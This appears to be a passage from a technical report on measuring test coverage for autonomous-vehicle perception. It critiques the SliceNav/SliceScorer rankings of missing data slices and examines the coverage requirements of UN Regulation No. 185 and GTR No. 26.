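More detail makes the problem much worse. With 20 conditions of three values each, there are about 3.5 billion combinations. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) uses this example and proposes covering every pair of values instead, which leaves 1,710 requirements. Covering every group of three values would leave 30,780. (The paper gives 10,260, apparently because it counts nine options per group instead of 27.) A single scene meets 190 of the pairwise requirements, one for each pair of conditions.

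SliceNav's eight dimensions have only 247 pairs of values, so a modest test set could cover every pair. But it might still have no example of a foggy highway at night, which combines three values. In simulation, a team can sometimes test every combination. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), for example, tests stop-sign detection on a grid of 972 combinations of weather, sun position and adversarial conditions.

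Some of the 3,840 combinations are unlikely to be real gaps, as with rain inside a tunnel. Rain under a clear sky is one example, and one of SliceNav's top two recommendations for construction zones is a rainy night with a clear sky. *ComOpT* (2021), a method for generating test scenarios, excludes impossible combinations such as a left turn on a straight road.

A long list of gaps is also hard to read. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) defines a shorter list that includes a combination only if it has too few examples and every broader combination has enough. If a test set has plenty of fog and plenty of night driving but no fog at night, the shorter list has one entry, "fog at night", instead of the 480 full combinations that contain it.

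### Finding weak groups in data already tested

Researchers have worked longer on a related problem called slice discovery, which is searching existing test results for groups on which a model does badly. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) introduced a tool for this called SliceFinder. In the paper's example, a model predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. Its average error score is 0.35, but for people with doctorates it is 0.56. SliceFinder lists a group only if the difference in error is large and statistically significant, and it corrects for the number of groups searched.

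SliceLine, by Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, ranks groups by a score that balances error against size:

score = a × (group error / overall error − 1) − (1 − a) × (all examples / group examples − 1),

where a is the weight given to error. Suppose a model fails on 5% of 10,000 frames overall and on 20% of 500 foggy frames. With a = 0.95, the foggy group scores 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 19 = 1.9. With only 50 foggy frames and the same failure rate, it would score −7.1. By default, SliceLine would not consider a group that small anyway, since it requires at least 1% of the data and never fewer than 32 examples. With no foggy frames, the formula divides by zero, and Sagadeeva and Boehm define it only for groups that have examples. If fog is absent from SliceLine's results, either the model copes with fog or nobody tested it.

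Slice discovery overlaps with SliceNav's problem. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) searches tested data too, ignoring combinations with fewer than ten examples, and found 4,808 weak combinations for a YOLOv8 detector on KITTI images. But it also predicts weak slices beyond the tested data. One method takes a known weak slice and swaps one of its tags for the most similar alternative. Across 40 slices predicted this way, the detector performed 64.6% worse than it did overall. When a language model proposed the slices instead, it performed 18.0% worse. *SliceLens* (2025) uses language models to suggest possible causes of failure and then checks them against images.

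HiBug2 generates a few dozen candidates, whereas SliceScorer ranks every missing combination, so a team can see where a particular gap ranks and why.

### Scoring two missing slices

Every missing slice has the same count in the test data, zero, so the count alone cannot put them in order. SliceScorer instead estimates how common each slice would be from the frequencies of its separate values. It assumes that the dimensions are independent and multiplies the frequencies. To avoid multiplying by zero when a value never occurs, it first smooths them:

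smoothed frequency = (examples with the value + 1) / (all examples + number of possible values).

If 59 of 2,950 examples show fog, the smoothed frequency is 60/2,954, or 2.0%. If none did, it would be 0.03%.

The score combines a rarity term and a neighbour-failure term. The rarity term rises as the estimated frequency falls. The neighbour-failure term is based on how badly the model did on up to five similar slices that have test results. To measure similarity, software converts each slice's description into a list of numbers and compares the lists. A neighbour counts only if its similarity is at least 0.3, and the paper caps the neighbour-failure term at 0.8.

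The following example applies a simplified version of the score to invented data. It calculates rarity as (1 − frequency)², using the paper's exponent of 2, and uses a weighted average for the neighbours. It omits a setting that adjusts the range of the frequencies. Both missing slices concern hazards at a suburban intersection with sparse traffic under a cloudy sky. Those five values have a combined frequency of 0.72%. One slice adds rain (10%), night (20%) and a wet road (15%), and the other adds snowfall (2%), day (80%) and snow on the road (5%).

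Suppose the rainy slice's five neighbours have similarities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, and the model fails on 70%, 60%, 80%, 50% and 40% of their examples. Averaging the failure rates, weighted by similarity, gives 2.45/4.0, or about 0.61. Suppose the same calculation gives 0.24 for the snowy slice.

| | Rainy night, wet road | Snowy day, snow on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated frequency | 1 in 46,000 | 1 in 174,000 |
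| Rarity term | 0.99996 | 0.99999 |
| Neighbour-failure term | 0.61 | 0.24 |

The snowy slice is almost four times rarer, but the rarity terms are practically identical, so the order depends on the neighbours. This would happen with nearly any two slices. Even if the most common value in each of the eight dimensions appeared in 60% of the data, the most common combination would make up only 1.7% of the data and have a rarity term of 0.97. All other combinations would fall between 0.97 and 1. Rescaling the frequencies could spread these values out, and the setting omitted here may do so, but the influence of rarity would then depend mainly on the scale chosen.

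The independence assumption also distorts the estimates. With the frequencies above, it implies that rain and a wet road occur together in 1.5% of examples. Roads are nearly always wet when it rains, so the figure should be close to 10%. If four-fifths of the roads are dry, the assumption also gives 8% for rain on a dry road, which hardly ever happens.

Aich and colleagues use "exposure" for the estimated frequency of a condition in the test data, not on the road. SliceScorer's rarity term is higher for conditions that are less frequent in that data, whereas Hüger's weights in RISC rise with exposure on the road. If a fleet has never recorded rain at night, SliceScorer cannot distinguish a city where this happens every week from one where it happens once a year.

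### How much risk the rankings found

Aich and colleagues ranked the missing slices using only the 2,950 initial examples. They then compared the rankings with the failures of the three models, WiseAD, DriveMM and Cosmos-Reason2-2B, on about 329,000 other examples from 15 datasets. More than half of these examples come from the same seven datasets as the initial ones, so this is an easier test than predicting failures in a new fleet's recordings.

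SliceFinder and SliceLine cannot rank missing slices, so the SliceNav team adapted them. The adapted SliceFinder adds the effect of each condition to the overall failure rate. If a model fails on 30% of examples overall, 45% in fog and 40% at night, the predicted failure rate for fog at night is 30 + 15 + 10 = 55%. The adapted SliceLine finds weak groups such as "fog" and applies their scores to every full combination that contains them.

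Regret@K measures how much of the risk a method misses in its first K recommendations, so lower is better:

| Model | K | SliceScorer | SliceFinder, adapted | SliceLine, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiseAD | 500 | 0.562 | 0.510 | 0.515 |
| WiseAD | 1,000 | 0.385 | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| WiseAD | 5,000 | 0.026 | 0.076 | 0.030 |
| DriveMM | 500 | 0.349 | 0.319 | 0.288 |
| DriveMM | 1,000 | 0.211 | 0.181 | 0.154 |
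| DriveMM | 5,000 | 0.013 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Cosmos | 500 | 0.485 | 0.442 | 0.392 |
| Cosmos | 1,000 | 0.311 | 0.245 | 0.252 |
| Cosmos | 5,000 | 0.015 | 0.053 | 0.019 |

At K = 5,000, SliceScorer missed 65% less risk than SliceFinder on DriveMM and 71% less on Cosmos. The paper reports these figures for the ODD, which has only 3,840 combinations, so K = 5,000 can only mean the whole list. Only the expanded list discussed below, which goes beyond the ODD, is long enough for 5,000 recommendations.

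The diversity scores support this reading. If diversity is the average share of dimensions in which two recommended slices differ, the full set of 3,840 combinations has a diversity of 0.621. SliceScorer's lists at K = 5,000 have a diversity of 0.620, so they probably contain nearly every missing slice, and a team that can test all of those does not need a ranking. SliceFinder's diversity is the same to four decimal places at K = 1,000 and K = 5,000 for all three models, which suggests that its list was cut short. The large reductions may therefore reflect list length more than ranking quality. Compared with SliceLine, the reductions are only 4% to 17%.

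At K = 500 and K = 1,000, where the order matters, SliceScorer had the highest Regret on all three models. On DriveMM at K = 1,000, it missed 37% more risk than SliceLine. The SliceFinder adaptation, which adds up the effects of single conditions, also had lower Regret than SliceScorer in all six comparisons. Testing even 500 slices with ten examples each would require 5,000 new examples, more than the whole initial test set. The paper gives no results for smaller budgets.

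Aich and colleagues reply that SliceScorer is meant to balance risk against diversity, and that the other methods concentrate on conditions already known to be bad. Diversity is a reasonable aim, since 50 variants of one rainy intersection may all reveal the same weakness. At K = 500, pairs of SliceScorer's recommendations differed on average in about 4.4 to 4.7 of the eight dimensions, compared with 4.2 to 4.3 for the other methods. But at K = 1,000, SliceLine's list for DriveMM was more diverse than SliceScorer's and better at finding risk.

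The ablations, in which the team removed one part of the formula at a time, also raise doubts about the rarity term:

| Version | WiseAD, Regret at K = 500 | Cosmos, Regret at K = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity only | 0.627 | 0.516 |
| Neighbours only | 0.558 | 0.486 |
| Both | 0.562 | 0.485 |

Adding rarity to the neighbour term made the result slightly worse on WiseAD and slightly better on Cosmos. The paper concludes that both parts contribute, but these differences are too small to show that rarity contributes. The small differences fit the calculation above, in which nearly every slice is about equally rare.

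The team also added values such as dusk, tunnels and icy roads, which produced over 91 million combinations, and ranked the slices outside the ODD. SliceScorer's Regret on these slices was never more than 0.006 below that of random selection. On WiseAD, the Regret of random selection fell from 0.999 at K = 1,000 to 0.356 at K = 5,000. A random order should find risk roughly in proportion to the number of slices, so this drop probably comes from how the team set up the comparison. These results are no evidence that SliceScorer can find dangerous conditions beyond the ODD.

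### Labels, questions and marks from other models

The comparison data depend on three other models. Qwen3-30B labelled the driving conditions in each image or video. For datasets without questions, GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and the correct answers. GPT-4.1 then judged whether the tested models' answers were right.

GPT-4.1 judged answers from text alone, so it could not check the image to catch mistakes by GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 missed a cyclist in fog and wrote that the road was clear, a model that correctly mentioned the cyclist would be marked wrong. Such errors would be most common in poor visibility, making those conditions appear riskier than they are. The eight datasets that Aich and colleagues added for the comparison supply 48% of its examples, and GPT-5.2 probably generated most of their questions.

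Correct answers can also mislead. Gangisetty (2026) reports in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* that driving models often give plausible answers without relying on the image, and that some confidently recommend an action when there is no image. A model that always advises slowing down could pass many questions about fog without detecting anything in the fog.

Four experts checked a sample of 100 examples and judged whether each proposed label was correct. Any two of them agreed on 83% of judgements on average, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.24. The formula is

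kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

An observed agreement of 0.826 and a kappa of 0.24 imply a chance agreement of 0.77. Chance agreement is that high only when one answer dominates, and here that answer must have made up about 87% of all judgements. It was presumably "correct", which would mean that the experts considered most labels right but seldom agreed on which ones were wrong.

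Even 87% label accuracy would still be a problem, because an example is placed in the right slice only if all its labels are correct. If errors were independent, all seven driving-condition labels would be correct in only 38% of examples. Real errors probably cluster in difficult images, so the share of examples with no errors may be higher. As in the SCOUT example, a few wrong labels can make a missing slice look tested.

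### Similar descriptions and similar failures

The neighbour term assumes that a model fails for the same reasons in slices with similar descriptions. This is plausible for two slices that both show heavy traffic in the rain and differ only in the type of junction. But descriptions that differ only in the word "day" or "night" can refer to very different images. The reflective strips in Kidd and Spivey's tests would have changed a description only slightly, yet they stopped the Mazda from braking. The descriptions in SliceNav all follow the same pattern, so the minimum similarity of 0.3 probably excludes few neighbours.

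A developer could check the assumption with existing data by hiding each tested slice's result in turn, predicting it from the neighbours and comparing the prediction with the actual failure rate. If text similarity predicted no better than the sum of single-condition effects, the sum would be preferable because it is simpler. The results at K = 500 and K = 1,000 suggest that this might happen.

Other models' failures could also help predict how a model will perform in untested conditions. Chen and colleagues compared the worst tenth of slices for four object detectors and found an average overlap of 86%. If one detector has been tested in fog at night and a new one has not, the first detector's results may predict the new one's performance there better than the new one's own results in daylight fog. The overlap was only 31% for image classifiers, so this would not work for every task.

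### From a recommendation to test evidence

SliceNav's predictions are at least repeatable. Aich and colleagues gave it 15 requests ten times each and measured how much the recommended lists overlapped. They did the same with GPT-5.2 working alone from a summary of the test results. At the average overlap, two 100-slice lists from SliceNav would share about 98 slices, and two from GPT-5.2 alone would share about 5. Repeatability lets someone else check why a slice was recommended, but SliceNav can still make the same mistake every time.

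A slice with a predicted risk still counts as missing from the test coverage, because nobody has tested the model in it. A high predicted risk is a reason to collect data. Slices with a low predicted risk are also missing, though a developer might be tempted to leave them out of the report. Aich and colleagues likewise describe SliceScorer as a way to prioritise tests and warn against treating it as a guarantee of safety.

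Collecting the data can also fail. In response to a request for missing foggy-highway slices, SliceNav's top two recommendations were both at intersections. It then searched a large store of driving videos, but the examples it retrieved belonged to only two slices, neither at an intersection. SliceNav flags such mismatches so that they do not count as evidence for the requested slice. Without that check, a team could have recorded the gap as closed.

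For another request about driving at night, SliceNav generated ten synthetic images, one for each recommended slice. Eight were for night slices, and Cosmos answered all the multiple-choice questions about them wrongly. If these eight examples are independent, the 95% lower bound on the failure rate on such examples is 69%, which is enough to show a serious weakness on synthetic night images. Each slice remains undercovered, however, because its single example is compatible with a failure rate as low as 5%.

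## UN Regulation No. 185: coverage as a condition of approval

SliceNav helps a developer decide what to test next, but not when to stop testing. UN Regulation No. 185 would involve government authorities in that second decision for cars that drive without supervision. It sets the conditions under which they can approve an automated driving system (ADS), and one condition is that the manufacturer's tests give "reasonable coverage" of the ODD. Manufacturers choose their own coverage metrics and targets, and the authority decides whether to accept them.

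The regulation applies to automation level 3 and above, where the system performs the whole driving task. It does not apply to driver assistance, such as Tesla's FSD or the AEB systems that Cicchino studied.

### Adopted by WP.29 but not yet in force

WP.29, the UN forum that writes international vehicle rules, adopted the text at its session of June 22–26, 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a register of the forum's documents. The regulation falls under a 1958 agreement by which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and the agreement's contracting parties can still object before it becomes law. The United Nations (2026) notified them on July 30, 2026, in a document that still calls the text a draft. The regulation will count as adopted and enter into force six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the parties have declared their disagreement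 by then.

A party that objects is not bound even if the regulation passes, and a party that agrees can still choose not to apply it from the first day. After adoption, the UN Secretary-General must tell all parties which of them have made either choice. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* states that the regulation takes effect in January 2027, but this depends on objections staying below the limit.

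WP.29 also produced a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, under a separate 1998 agreement. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the GTR's main elements include a safety case, tests in simulation, on a track and on the road, and monitoring after deployment. Its legal effect differs from that of Regulation No. 185. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to begin a process to bring all or part of a GTR into its national law, and must notify WP.29 in writing if it finds that it cannot.

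The United States belongs to the 1998 agreement, and its manufacturers certify their own vehicles. GTR No. 26 will therefore not require them to demonstrate coverage unless NHTSA writes such a rule. For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and taking comments until July 31, 2027.

Coverage was not a new subject for European assessors, although Foretellix calls Regulation No. 185 the first to require proof of ODD coverage. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, already combine performance requirements and tests with documents from the manufacturer. According to the recitals, these documents must demonstrate that the system is free of unreasonable risk "in the relevant scenarios". Guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has an appendix on generating and covering scenarios. The EU regulation applies to fewer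 systems than Regulation No. 185, which also includes level 3 systems that can hand control back to a driver.

### What a manufacturer has to document

The official text is document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137, with amendments from June 2026. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, has published a summary with quotations from the paragraphs on coverage. The table follows that summary, including its paragraph numbers:

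| Paragraph | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 5.3.2.13 | The manufacturer describes how it identifies and generates scenarios for nominal, critical and failure situations. |
| 7.3.2.14 | The manufacturer describes how it selects scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, including some in which the ADS has to start a fallback response. |
| 7.3.2.16(a) | The manufacturer explains the methodology, metrics and targets that it used to determine reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries. |
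| 8.3.2.1.2 | The assessor verifies that the combined coverage of simulation, track and road tests supports the claims in the safety case. |
| 8.3.2.4.1.5 | The assessor verifies that the tests are suitable, particularly in coverage, consistency and relevance. |
| 8.3.1.4(g) | The safety case counts as robust only if the tests give reasonable coverage of foreseeable conditions, including those at and beyond the ODD's boundaries. |

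The first number should probably be 7.3.2.13. A proposed correction to the GTR, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, shows that the GTR's paragraph numbers are two lower than the UN Regulation's, and Foretellix seems to have mixed the two numbering systems. A European Commission proposal confirms that 8.3.2.1.2 concerns coverage. A manufacturer should check the numbers and wording of the other paragraphs against the official text before relying on them.

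Nominal situations are normal driving. In a critical situation, the ADS must act promptly to avoid a crash or make it less severe. In a failure situation, a fault such as a broken sensor compromises the ADS's ability to drive. Scenarios for all three must come from recorded data, expert knowledge and random sampling. Combining these sources makes sense because each can miss something different. Random sampling, for example, draws only from ranges that someone has defined.

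The requirement to state metrics and targets goes further than RISC, which has no threshold for an undercovered slice. But a manufacturer can make a target easier to reach by requiring fewer examples of each condition, as the highD scores showed.

A manufacturer could also make the target easier by excluding fog from the ODD. This is legitimate and often wise, but the manufacturer still has to show through tests what happens when a car runs into fog, because the evidence must extend beyond the ODD's boundaries. In fog, the ADS must then recognise that it has left its ODD, which is close to the task that Tesla's degradation detection allegedly failed to perform.

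### A definition that combines two measurements

Annex 7, as quoted by Foretellix, defines coverage as the degree to which scenarios "sufficiently incorporate driving situations" to validate the relevant requirements. Under the annex, coverage can be measured on the input scenarios, and also on the behavioural competencies and key performance indicators (KPIs) demonstrated in the tests. A behavioural competency is something the ADS must be able to do, such as changing lanes safely. A KPI is a measured quantity, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle.

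The second measurement is useful because counting scenarios would miss runs that do not test what they were meant to test. For example, if an engineer simulates a cut-in to test emergency braking, but the other car accelerates away and the ADS never has to brake, the run has not tested braking.

It also risks confusing coverage with performance, a mistake that Foretellix has warned against elsewhere. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in 50 foggy test runs and the ADS brakes in time in 35. The coverage figure is 50 runs, and the performance figure is a 70% success rate. These belong in separate columns, because if a manufacturer reported "70% coverage of braking in fog", an assessor could not tell whether 30% of the planned tests were missing or the ADS had failed to brake in time in 30% of the runs.

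### Guidance on evaluating coverage

The European Commission proposed an explanation of paragraph 8.3.2.1.2 on April 30, 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), assessors can evaluate coverage on four items and their interdependencies:

- the operational environment, such as a motorway at night in rain
- behavioural competencies, such as stopping for a stationary vehicle
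- scenario types or categories, such as a cut-in
- compliance with the rules of the road, such as keeping a safe distance

According to a footnote, no single item can robustly document coverage. De Gelder, Singh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about metrics in the SUNRISE review.

Perception slices fit best under the first item, but the word "interdependencies" also matters, because a combination may be untested even when each of its entries has been tested. Suppose a manufacturer lists 12 environments, 8 competencies, 10 scenario categories and 6 traffic rules. Covering each entry separately means covering 36 entries, but there are 5,760 ways to combine one entry from each list, and the manufacturer and the assessor have to agree on how many of those combinations to cover.

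The proposal was a contribution to a longer guidance document, and its wording may have changed since April. WP.29 had a version of the guidance dated November 13 at its November 16–20, 2026 session. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 as the possible adoption date. The regulation could therefore be in force for more than a month before WP.29 adopts the guidance on how to apply it.

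### How an assessor judges the evidence

An approval authority, or a technical service it designates, audits the manufacturer's safety management and examines the safety case. The manufacturer must also show that its test environments, including simulators, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

Those criteria matter because the regulation combines coverage from simulation, track and road. This is reasonable, since an assessment should not depend on a child running in front of a real car, but the total can hide how little evidence comes from outside the simulator. Suppose a safety case contains 2,000 simulated encounters with pedestrians in fog, 40 on a track and 6 on the road, with no failures. If all the encounters are independent and equally representative, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.15%. The bound is 6.3% for the track and road tests together, and 39% for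 the road tests alone. The 0.15% figure is valid only if simulated fog affects the sensors as real fog does, so an assessor should ask for coverage by test environment as well as in total.

The assessor also has to notice conditions that the manufacturer left out. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International, an engineering standards body, proposed in April 2026 that assessors could name missing scenarios, request further evidence on them, and ask for variations on tested scenarios. An assessor who had read Kidd and Spivey's study could then ask a manufacturer that had tested pedestrians in black and white clothing to repeat the tests with reflective strips. This would guard against manufacturers choosing only convenient conditions, though it depends on what the assessor knows.

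Authorities can also run confirmatory tests. A European Commission proposal, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let assessors consider the system description and the claims in the safety case when they choose scenarios. A few tests cannot establish a low failure rate. An ADS that fails in one out of ten foggy encounters would still pass ten independent tests in fog about 35% of the time. Confirmatory tests are better for checking whether the manufacturer's results are believable.

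Two competent authorities could still disagree about what is reasonable. Because the parties to the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, manufacturers may be tempted to apply where the interpretation is most lenient. The guidance is meant to make decisions more consistent. Authorities can also compare their interpretations at a new series of implementation workshops, the first of which was held on October 15, 2026.

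### What this requires of perception

None of the coverage paragraphs that Foretellix quotes contains a numerical threshold. This fits what Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, told WP.29 in March 2026: the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise describes the draft GTR as emphasising the safety case instead of prescribing a single performance metric.

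Foretellix nevertheless describes reasonable coverage as a pass/fail criterion. The two accounts are compatible, because an authority can reject a safety case for poor coverage even if no numerical threshold requires it to.

The quoted paragraphs also do not require a miss rate for each slice. A manufacturer could meet a coverage target for night driving and report only the overall test result. The assessor can and should ask for the miss rate for each slice, because the safety case has to support claims about the whole ODD. The table of slices in SMIRK's safety case revealed the high miss rate for occluded pedestrians.

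Because the regulation concerns the complete driving system, weak perception is harder to find. Suppose a car's camera misses 30% of pedestrians at night and its radar misses 5%. If the misses are independent and either sensor can trigger braking, the car misses 1.5% of them. In 200 night tests it would miss about three pedestrians, and nobody could tell from those outcomes alone that the camera was poor. The weak camera may be acceptable for the car's ordinary safety, since redundancy exists to compensate for such weaknesses.

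If the radar fails, the car relies on a camera that misses nearly one pedestrian in three until the car stops or a driver takes over. The regulation's failure situations could expose this problem, but only if the manufacturer simulates a radar fault at night. If the manufacturer tests radar faults by day and pedestrians at night, both conditions count as covered, but the tests don't reveal the problem.

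The regulation's definitions also affect what perception systems have to detect. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". Other experts replied that an annex already lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that they agreed to consider the proposal further.

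Some newer systems may not produce a separate perception result. In an end-to-end system, a single AI model does everything from interpreting the sensor data to deciding how to drive, and it need not produce a list of objects that an evaluator could compare with labels. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the working group examine whether such systems need their own requirements, citing the limited insight into how they make decisions and the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident.

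The quoted paragraphs also do not require manufacturers to publish their coverage results. A buyer could learn that an authority had accepted a car's coverage, but not how many pedestrians at night the tests included. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the industry group that challenged the US braking standard, wants to limit disclosure further. In comments on the draft GTR, it asks for confidentiality agreements with everyone who reviews a safety case and for redacted public versions where appropriate. A safety case can reveal years of engineering work, so the concern is legitimate. But a manufacturer could publish the number of tests and failures in fog without revealing how its software works.

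In its comments on the same draft, Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, argues for accessible safety data and wants crash reports to include the miles driven with the ADS engaged. The mileage would be more useful if manufacturers broke it down by light and weather, as the nine Tesla crashes in poor visibility showed.

### Fixed or flexible targets

The main argument for letting manufacturers set their own targets is that automated vehicles differ. A slow shuttle on a single campus and a lorry on a motorway need different tests, and a target that suits one may be far too strict or too lax for the other. The Alliance asks for validation scaled to risk that recognises this diversity. AAMVA (2026), which represents US motor vehicle administrators, also prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones. A fixed list of tests may also lead manufacturers to design for the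 test rather than the road, as Kidd and Spivey suspected with standard mannequins.

Yet the Alliance also complains that the draft GTR is too vague. It objects that the draft gives no guidance on how many scenarios are "sufficient" and defines no threshold for completing validation, which leaves manufacturers with "an infinite test space". It wants objective criteria for the result and freedom in how to reach it. Consumer Reports also wants objective criteria. It argues that without them, neither manufacturers nor NHTSA could determine whether a system meets the draft's benchmark of a "competent and careful human driver".

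The two organisations disagree more about who should check the evidence. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The Alliance opposes pre-deployment review in the United States and says no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the GTR envisages. If the Alliance is right about capacity, the case for fixed minimums is stronger, because an assessor with little time or expertise can check a number more easily than judge whether an argument is reasonable.

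Flexible targets also make approvals hard to compare. Suppose two manufacturers have the same ODD, but one requires 30 independent examples of each condition and the other requires 3,000. If both meet their targets without a failure, both can truthfully report full coverage, but the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in each condition is 9.5% for the first and 0.1% for the second.

Public opinion seems to favour a minimum standard for perception. In a survey of 2,130 US adults that Consumer Reports commissioned in December 2024, 59% strongly supported and 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" to ensure that automated vehicles detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver would. The question did not cover the difficult issues of how strict the test should be and which conditions it should include.

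A regulator could set a minimum amount of evidence for a few conditions in which a miss is both likely and deadly, such as pedestrians on unlit roads, and let manufacturers set the other targets. FMVSS No. 127 does something similar by requiring pedestrian braking in darkness as well as daylight. Even without a minimum, regulators could require every manufacturer to report the number of independent examples and failures for each condition, which would make weak targets visible while leaving manufacturers free to choose their methods.

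National rules may become stricter first. In January 2026, China's representative told the drafting group's parent body that the country's regulation builds on the draft GTR with additional and more detailed provisions. A binding minimum at UN level would need an amendment, because the guidance introduces no new obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' description of the May 2026 draft. The working group expects at least two rounds of amendments, and the final drafts are due by January 2029 under its mandate, as listed by GlobalAutoRegs.
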